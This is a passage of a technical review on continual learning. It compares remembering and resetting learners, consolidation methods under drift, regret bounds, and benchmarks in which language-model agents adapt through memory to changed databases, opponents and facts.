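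Lanzillotta and colleagues derive the general rule in the same way, for a series of tasks that each last $N$ steps:

1. Multiply each learner's transient error by $N$ to get its total extra error while learning, $\Delta = N\delta$.
2. Remembering helps when the saving per step is larger than the permanent handicap, which means $(\Delta_{reset} - \Delta_{joint})/N > I$.
3. Solve for the duration at which the two sides are equal:

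$$N_{critical} = \frac{\Delta_{reset} - \Delta_{joint}}{I}$$

For a series of tasks, $\Delta$ and $I$ are averaged over the tasks. The rule requires $I$ to be positive and both learners to approach a final error, so that $\Delta$ grows more slowly than $N$. If $I$ is zero or negative, the rule gives no duration beyond which remembering must hurt. Because $\Delta$ can depend on $N$, the formula gives a simple number only when the tasks are long enough for both totals to level off.

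The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of two kinds of memory, because the joint learner keeps both its old weights and its old data. Suppose a third robot keeps its stride of 5 when it reaches the damp floor, but trains only on that floor. Its losses add up to about 2.8 however long it stays, and it never does worse than the joint robot. In this example, all of the benefit of remembering comes from the old weights. Lanzillotta and colleagues point out that such a "warm-start" learner has the same instability as the resetting one but a different transient error. They leave testing it on real benchmarks to future work.

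### How drift moves the break-even point

Lanzillotta and colleagues map which learner performs best for different task durations and drift sizes. In their model, the best weights for each task are those for the previous task plus a random step with an average squared length of $\sigma^2$, so the tasks drift without a preferred direction.

A simplified version of their calculation explains the map. After $k$ tasks, the joint learner is heading for the average of all the past solutions, which gives it an instability of about $k\sigma^2/6$. The resetting learner always restarts from the same region, so its squared distance from the current solution is about $s + k\sigma^2$, where $s$ is the distance it would have to cover without any drift. With a learning rate of 0.1 and inputs that vary equally in every direction, its total extra error is about 2.5 times that squared distance. The joint learner's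 own transient error is small enough to ignore, so the break-even duration is about

$$N_{critical} \approx \frac{2.5\,(s + k\sigma^2)}{k\sigma^2/6} = 15\left(1 + \frac{s}{k\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $s$ set to 1, this gives the following break-even durations in steps:

| Drift per task, $\sigma^2$ | After 10 tasks | After 50 tasks | After 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,515 | 315 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 18 | 15 |

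Remembering helps most when tasks are short, the drift is small and few tasks have gone by. After very many tasks, the size of the drift no longer affects how much remembering helps. A larger drift makes old data more misleading, but it also moves the correct solution further from the resetting learner's starting point, and the two effects cancel. A warm-start learner would not face this growing distance, because it starts each task near the previous solution.

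The exact break-even duration depends on the model. In a simulation of 50 tasks in which some inputs mattered more than others, it was 41 steps at the largest drift. It rose only to 49 steps when Lanzillotta and colleagues made alternate tasks depend most on different inputs.

This map varies task distance and task duration, but not transition width. Each task stays fixed for $N$ steps and then switches abruptly to the next, even when the path through all the tasks looks smooth.

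### Tests on photographs and robot arms

Lanzillotta and colleagues ran the two learners on three benchmarks. CLEAR has ten tasks, each with photographs from a different year. The second benchmark, which they built themselves, consists of five unrelated datasets of cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. The third is MT10, a set of ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as closing a drawer or inserting a peg. The table gives average accuracy or success rate on the current task, in per cent:

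| Benchmark | Resetting learner | Joint learner | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 46.5 | 68.1 | +21.6 |
| Five unrelated datasets | 47.0 | 43.0 | −4.0 |
| MT10 | 51.4 | 27.4 | −24.0 |

Learning from old photographs helped with new ones, while unrelated datasets interfered with each other, as did robot tasks. The main difference is how much successive tasks have in common. The results don't show that keeping old knowledge helps more when change is gradual, because both image benchmarks switch abruptly between separate tasks.

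The instability estimate for the five unrelated datasets was 1.7 points, less than half of the joint learner's 4-point deficit. The rest must come from slower learning. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, this can happen when a new task needs features that earlier tasks never used. The joint learner learns those features only from the new task's share of its training, so by the fifth equally sized task, the extra error from learning them can be up to five times as large.

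The joint learner in the robot test had a similar problem. It collected 100,000 steps of experience per training round, compared with 20,000 for each resetting learner, but divided them among all the tasks so far. Once all ten tasks were active, each got only 10,000 steps. Joint training with almost any other task helped with closing a drawer and inserting a peg, but most partner tasks made pushing an object or pressing a button harder.

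To test the effect of duration, Lanzillotta and colleagues gave the learners more updates per year of photographs in CLEAR:

| Updates per task | Resetting learner | Joint learner | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 46.5 | 68.1 | 21.6 |
| 6,000 | 56.2 | 71.3 | 15.1 |
| 9,000 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 11 |
| 12,000 | 64.1 | 73.2 | 10 |

The benefit of remembering shrank as expected, but more slowly than the $1/N$ rule that Lanzillotta and colleagues say it follows. With four times as many updates, it fell from 21.6 points to 10, rather than to the 5.4 expected under that rule. The training schedule may explain the difference. It lowered the learning rate towards zero over each task, so the rate stayed high for longer in longer tasks, which could have delayed convergence.

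None of the three benchmarks shows the crossing itself. On CLEAR, the final gap between the learners shrank to almost zero, so the theory predicts no crossing. On the other two, the joint learner was already behind at the shortest duration tested.

In a more controlled test with CIFAR-10, the estimated instability was 1.4 points when 10% of the training images had wrong labels, 4.7 points at 30% and 13.7 points at 50%. Shuffling all the pixels gave 0.1 points. This fits the earlier evidence that new answers conflict with old knowledge more than new inputs do. However, the test images kept their correct labels, so the label experiment measures damage from bad training data more than adaptation to a new rule.

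### Choosing how much to remember

Lanzillotta and colleagues also tested a compromise, the Window algorithm, which trains on the last $W$ tasks and keeps its weights. When tasks follow a random walk, a longer window contains more outdated data, but it also gives the learner a target that moves less from one task to the next. The total cost has the form

$$aW + \frac{b}{W}$$

where $a$ is the cost of outdated data and $b$ the cost of following a moving target. The best window is therefore $\sqrt{b/a}$. In their simulations, it varied with task duration as follows:

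| Steps per task | Best window, in tasks | Best window, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 173 |
| 10 | 17 | 170 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

For the three shorter task durations, the best memory covers roughly the same number of training steps, however many tasks they contain. A single 1,000-step task is longer than that, so with tasks of this length the learner does best with no old data. The Window learner matched or beat both the joint and the resetting learner at every duration. But Lanzillotta and colleagues calculated its window from the true statistics of the drift, which a learner in the real world would have to estimate.

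The best window also depends on how the tasks move. Lanzillotta and colleagues find that a window of one task is best when tasks keep moving in one direction, because old data soon becomes misleading, and that a longer window is always better when tasks stay scattered around a fixed centre. The second result can't hold for very long tasks, because a learner that trains only on the current task eventually fits it better than one that compromises with old tasks. Smooth change can therefore favour either remembering or forgetting. For example, old strides become less useful as a floor gets steadily more slippery, but they can stay useful when the floor changes abruptly among a few familiar surfaces.

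### Consolidation against resetting under steady drift

Chua and colleagues (ICML 2026) conclude that an agent's main difficulty under gradual change is preserving useful knowledge, rather than being able to learn. They used the four-room world, with a chance of slipping that drifted, and four simulated bodies whose mass drifted: Half-Cheetah, Walker, Quadruped and Humanoid.

The base learners were DQN in the four rooms and TD3, a method for continuous movements, with the simulated bodies. Chua and colleagues added four kinds of treatment to them:

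- *Plasticity injection* freezes the last layer halfway through training and adds a fresh trainable copy, without changing the network's outputs at first.
- Continual backpropagation is Dohare and colleagues' resetting method, which Chua and colleagues include in the comparisons with simulated bodies.
- A version of EWC updates its estimates of which weights matter every 10,000 steps, so it needs no marked task switch.
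- Synaptic consolidation uses chains of slower weight copies. After every training step, neighbouring copies move slightly towards each other, so a brief change affects mainly the fast copies and a lasting one gradually reaches the slow ones.

Chua and colleagues also applied consolidation to *successor features*, which separate what an agent expects to happen from how much reward it brings. For example, if a robot expects an action to lead it past three markers worth 2 points each and into two slips worth −1 each, the action is worth 4 points. In their agents, the network learns the features itself.

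In the four rooms, DQN with either form of consolidation did better than DQN with plasticity injection. With the simulated bodies, both forms did better than either method of refreshing the network. Continual backpropagation generally did no better than plain TD3 and collapsed completely on the Humanoid. Synaptic consolidation learned faster than EWC, especially with the two more complex bodies, and the combination with successor features usually did best. Chua and colleagues plot averages over five runs but don't list the scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

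Further tests ruled out some simple explanations for the advantage of consolidated successor features. On the Humanoid, larger versions of plain TD3, and of TD3 with EWC, plasticity injection or continual backpropagation, still did worse, although they had more weights. Neither moving the plasticity injection to 25% or 75% of the way through training nor changing how often continual backpropagation reset units made much difference. Chains with six or more copies worked better than shorter ones, which suggests that the slow copies were useful.

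Chua and colleagues measured only rewards, so their experiments don't establish that plasticity was intact. A reset can't help much if the network hasn't yet lost its ability to learn, and longer runs might have given the refreshing methods more to repair. The runs with simulated bodies lasted 2 million steps, whereas Dohare and colleagues' ant improved for about 3 million steps on a constant floor before it got worse. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different learning methods.

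Consolidation may also help for reasons unrelated to drift. When Chua and colleagues limited the mass changes to 25% of the maximum, consolidating the ordinary reward estimates generally worked better than consolidating successor features. Conditions in those runs were nearly constant, so the slow copies may have helped by making training steadier. A run with constant mass would show how much of the benefit remains without drift.

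### Whether returning conditions explain the advantage

The noisy sine wave in Chua and colleagues' main tests keeps returning to old values, so consolidation may have helped because those values recur rather than because they change gradually.

Suppose the robot's best stride on one floor follows a wave between 2 and 5. A stride fixed at 3.5 has an average loss of 1.125 however long the wave continues. On another floor, the best stride starts at 5 and shortens by 0.1 a day, so a robot that keeps its stride at 5 has a loss of 1 after 10 days and 9 after 30. Keeping an old stride is tolerable on the first floor but increasingly harmful on the second, even though the two floors can change equally fast at times.

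Chua and colleagues repeated the tests with the irregular sine wave and the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random drift around an average. Consolidation still improved stability with the irregular wave, so the benefit of consolidation doesn't depend entirely on a regular cycle. But the added benefit of successor features shrank. Consolidated successor features did worse than consolidated reward estimates on the Quadruped and Humanoid with the irregular wave, and the two did about equally well on the simulated bodies with the random process. Chua and colleagues suggest that successor features are less useful when the changes are harder to predict.

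In both variations, the agent still keeps meeting familiar conditions, but at less regular times, because the irregular wave stays within a limited range and the random process keeps returning close to its average. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' terms, the changes stay within bounds, which is when a long memory is most likely to help. A mass that only increased would be a better test of whether gradual change itself favours consolidation.

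The box rewards also recur in the four-room experiments, where agents go through both versions twice. Consolidated successor features helped agents relearn these tasks faster under both the irregular wave and the random process. This is good evidence that consolidation helps when old goals return, but these goals changed in a single step rather than gradually.

Chua and colleagues varied the size and pattern of the drift but included no matching run in which the slip probability or mass jumped. They could make one by presenting the masses from a smooth run in random order, with the same number of episodes on each but larger jumps between them. If consolidation still outperformed resetting, its advantage would not depend on gradual change. Adding smooth and abrupt runs that never return to an old mass would separate the effect of recurrence from that of transition width.

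### What worst-case guarantees say about jumps and drift

Research on online learning uses another comparison, *regret*, which is a learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had by always making the best choice for the current conditions. When conditions don't change, standard methods for simple problems can keep regret over $n$ rounds to about $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring constants.

Suppose a world has $L$ fixed stretches of equal length in $T$ rounds, and the learner knows when each one starts. It can restart each time, giving a total regret of about

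$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{L}} = \sqrt{LT}$$

If the world drifts, the learner can instead restart every $B$ rounds. Learning afresh in each block costs about $T/\sqrt{B}$ in total. If $V$ is the total change in the expected losses over the run, outdated knowledge costs up to about $BV$. Longer blocks reduce the first cost and raise the second. The two are equal when $B = (T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about

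$$V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

Lanzillotta and colleagues cite a bound of this form from Besbes, Gur and Zeevi's work on changing optimisation problems. A designer who knows $L$ and $V$ can choose the restart schedule with the smaller bound. For 10,000 rounds and a total change of 1, the results are:

| How the change happens | $\sqrt{LT}$ | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 141 | 464 | 141 |
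| Ten equal jumps | 332 | 464 | 332 |
| A small change every round | 10,000 | 464 | 464 |

The guarantee is weaker for steady drift because the learner never gets a long stretch of data from one fixed task. After a single abrupt change, all new data stays relevant for the rest of the run. Under drift, older observations are always slightly out of date, and the most recent ones are too few to average out much noise.

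These numbers are worst-case limits on regret that leave out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, so a learner won't necessarily do about three times worse under drift than after a jump. In the two-motor example, the robot that changed tasks in a hundred small turns made far smaller errors on its current task than the one that jumped. The limits also have to cover harder changes, including ones an opponent might choose to make learning difficult. A learner that anticipates predictable changes, such as a regular sine wave, can do better than the limit.

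The guarantees apply to learners simpler than deep networks, and regret measures only how well a learner performs on the current task. A learner could have low regret even if it has forgotten every earlier task or is losing its ability to learn the next one.

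## Tests in which the world changes around a language-model system

Most of the learners described so far adapt by changing their weights, but a system built on a language model can also adapt while its weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of adaptation. At the first, the model uses information in its *context*, the text it is processing, and loses it when the session ends. At the second, the system saves notes or files externally and reads them in later sessions. At the third, its weights change after release. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test of the third level against the first, which trains 20 facts into a model one at a time, then compares its answers with those of the original model given the relevant fact in its prompt.

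### Old notes in a new world

Suppose the robot keeps a notebook and writes "use a stride of 5" after a month on the dry floor. When the floor turns to ice, it reads the note and falls. This is interference, even though the model's weights have not changed. If the robot replaces the note with "use a stride of 2", it loses the dry-floor stride all at once, even if the floor changed gradually. Recording both strides and when to use each avoids both problems, as long as the robot can tell the floors apart.

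Often the agent gets no notice that the world has changed. *GLOVE* (2026) includes a simulated online shop in which "warm color" first means yellow and later means red. The instructions and the shop's pages stay the same, so only the reward shows that the stored rule is out of date. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) alters an agent's databases without notice and includes a stable control for comparison. In this test, an agent that relies on an outdated note makes real changes to the data.

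Notes can also go wrong when the world is stable. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising removes detail, so the stored version gradually becomes less accurate. For example, "a stride of 5 on dry floors" might become "a stride of 5".

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, test whether language-model systems improve with experience. Their "task" is a whole sequence of problems, and each problem is an *instance*. A *variant* is a version of the environment, and a *schedule* puts the instances in order and sets when one variant replaces another. The benchmark has six tasks with 301 instances in total:

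| Task | Instances | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | More transmitters become visible in three stages |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | The bugs come from one code project, then from another |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | Five studies with different patients and variable names |
| Querying a database | 40 | The database changes after question 20 |
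| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent changes four times, twice to an earlier one |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | The store whose records the agent can see |

In the transmitter, survival and sales tasks, the facts stay fixed and only the agent's view of them changes, so correct knowledge from earlier in the sequence never becomes outdated. The database and poker tasks are better tests of how an agent handles outdated knowledge.

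Asawa and colleagues run each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every instance. The difference in reward is the system's *gain*. To compare tasks, they divide the gain by the room for improvement. If a system averages 0.2 with resets and 0.4 without them, and the maximum is 1, it gains 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%.

### A database that changes after question 20

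The database contains Amazon products and reviews in three groups: office products, electronics and musical instruments. The agent gets no description of the tables, and many column names are cryptic abbreviations. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that has to search for the right table might use nine queries and score 0.4, but if it already knows where to look, it might use one query and score 0.93.

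After question 20, an unannounced migration makes four changes:

- The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but keeps the old price column.
- The office-product reviews get a new column for verified purchases, filled in for only 70% of rows.
- The dates of musical-instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear.
- The table of musical-instrument attributes gets a new name and loses some rows, and another table replaces it.

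These changes differ in how easy they are to notice. A query that uses the old name of the attributes table fails with an error, but one that uses the old electronics prices still runs and returns a plausible number, so the agent may suspect nothing until its answer is marked wrong. Deleting every note at the first error would be a mistake, because much of what the agent learned about the database still holds.

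### Results by system

"Full history" in the table means that the model keeps as much of its past experience as fits in its context. With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes. Mem0 stores short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress long conversations. The overall gains come from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page as of 25 November 2026. The other figures are Asawa and colleagues' totals from June. The maximum database reward is 40, and poker gains are in big blinds, the larger of the game's two forced bets.

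| System | Overall gain, % | Database reward | Database gain | Poker gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 23.2 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.9 | 58.5 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 22.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 | −17.0 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 15.7 | 9.6 | −41.0 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 13.9 | 8.3 | −37.8 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 3.7 | −201.6 |
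| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 15.5 | 15.0 | 11.5 | −102.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 20.5 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 17.0 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 32.9 |

The leaderboard still lists the same twelve systems as in June, although its page shows GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 near the top of other benchmarks. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best current models. Asawa (2026) adds in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that the sequences are of medium length and may not have reached the limits of keeping the full history in context.

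Experience helped every system with the database, despite the migration. In poker, it hurt five of the twelve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds when the program reset it before every hand, but only 115 with a notepad. The same model gained slightly from its full history, so the notes are a more likely cause than the model. Bluffing loses money against one opponent, which calls every bet, but works against another that usually folds without a strong hand. A note about one could therefore lose money against the other, though Asawa and colleagues don't test this explanation. They ran the reset version only once per system, so the published margins of error don't include chance variation in that baseline.

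These totals don't show how well a system recovers after a change, because they pool the instances before and after it. Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into a "stability" part, from the first instance of each variant, and a "plasticity" part, from the rest. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability, while full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. But in the database task, the only first instances are questions 1 and 21, and the system has no experience to use at question 1, so the stability part depends on question 21 alone.

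### Measuring recovery

In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the database task before and after the migration, using two kinds of memory. In both, a second agent writes notes after each question. In the first, this agent sees only a record of the completed work. In the second, it can also query the database to check its notes. After the migration, the first version kept the outdated note "Use attrs_g3", while the second recorded the new table, "product_attributes_g3".

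Average reward over the first 20 questions was 0.49 without checking and 0.54 with it. Calculated from the totals for the whole run, the averages over the last 20 were 0.51 and 0.59. Neither system's average fell after the migration, but the earlier averages include the first questions, when the memory was nearly empty. The migration's effect on reward is unknown, because the runs without a migration used different models and only 30 questions. The benefit of checking is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for total reward (22.6 with checking and 20.0 without) overlap.

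In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents choose among four actions, from mild to strong, and have to discover which features of a case call for a stronger one. In a security scenario, for instance, failed logins might matter and the time of day might not. Partway through, without notice, one relevant feature stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. The agents can test cases of their own at any time, and the results stay in the context, so after the change it contains both outdated and new evidence. The benchmark also includes a control in which nothing changes.

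Performance fell by an average of 26.9 points when the rule changed. All six models that had learned something useful before the change finished 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Over the whole run, scores averaged 6.2 points higher in the control. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol scored about the same in both conditions. Even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified only about 64% of what had changed.

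### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compare eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, a small open language model:

- GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE edits a playbook.
- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT also keeps the model's outputs close to those of its previous version, much like learning without forgetting.
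- GRPO generates several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. SDPO learns from pairs of the model's own better and worse answers.
- Cartridges trains a compact memory that the model reads before each question. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

The methods that worked best depended on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Test | Better suited | Less suited |
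|---|---|---|---|
| New domains | Using software tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA, ACE |
| Changed facts | Monthly edits to Wikipedia | GRPO | SDFT |
| Slow drift with a weak signal | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT, SDPO, Cartridges | GEPA, ACE, GRPO |
| State left by the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | ACE, SFT | Not tested |

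GEPA improved by almost 40% on the finance questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three domains. Staying close to its previous version helped it keep useful skills, but would also make outdated facts harder to replace.

In the Wikipedia test, SDFT's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. But many of the supposed changes were only edits to formatting or wording. When Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones either. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the new facts, compared with 0.17 for an untrained model. After these corrections, the evidence that SDFT damages unrelated facts is weak, but there is still modest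 evidence that reinforcement learning updates facts better.

GRPO did badly on the company reports, where the reward depended on whether the share price rose or fell over the next 30 days. Luck affects that outcome so much that the method can reinforce a bad prediction. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but by the end only one future year remained, with 50 test reports, so that score has a standard error of about 7 points.

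The email test used chains of steps in which each step depended on an earlier one, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. ACE raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40%, but the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. These results don't show which method is better, because each was tested on a different model.

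### Phasing in new training data

Developers can also update a language model by continuing its pretraining on large amounts of new text. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes and colleagues (2025) trained models on several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens (word pieces) of each. Both replay and gradient alignment, which favours updates that help with both old and new examples, made learning more stable. Adding a little replay was a better use of computing power than enlarging the model, but adding a lot of replay was a worse use.

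Larger shifts in the data can also cause forgetting. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites forgetting of English after a switch to German, and studies the bigger jump from artificial data, such as strings of nested brackets, to ordinary language. Models forgot the artificial data after an abrupt switch. With the same total compute, models kept improving on the artificial data when it made up 5% of every batch from start to finish. This second schedule has no transition, and its models had seen the artificial data just before the final test, so the comparison is evidence for continued rehearsal rather than for gradual change.

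*Data Mixing Agent* (2025) uses a trained program to adjust the mixture of old and new text during training, based on how the model is doing. The speed of the transition therefore depends on the learner, as in AgarCL.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) comes closest to testing transition width. It compared a hard switch between two mixtures of pretraining data with a linear ramp, using a 16-billion-parameter model and the same number of tokens for both schedules. The model trained with the ramp scored about 0.5 points higher. Because only one ramp was tested, the result doesn't show how the benefit depends on the ramp's length, and a small gain in overall score doesn't show whether the model remembered more of the old data.

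### What these tests cannot separate

None of these tests varies the width of the transition while keeping the old and new conditions fixed. Liu and Mou did this with a small language model on artificial text tasks, but the model learned only through its weights. If an agent does worse after question 20 in the database task, the cause could be outdated notes, harder questions, a more confusing database or the suddenness of the migration. Wang and colleagues' control shows how much harm a change does compared with no change, but not whether a slower change would do less. Harrington and colleagues' changed facts and slow trends also differ in subject, scoring and noise, so GRPO's success with one and failure with the other may have nothing to do with the speed of change.

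A designer could test transition width with the same database and a matched set of questions. The abrupt version would make all four changes after question 20. An interpolated version could make one change after each of questions 10, 17, 24 and 30. A mixed version would send each question from 11 to 30 to either the old or the new database, with the new one becoming more likely. All three would begin with ten questions on the old database and end with ten on the new one. In the mixed version, an agent that deleted a note after one failed query might need it again two questions later. It would therefore have to learn which database it was using as well as what had changed.
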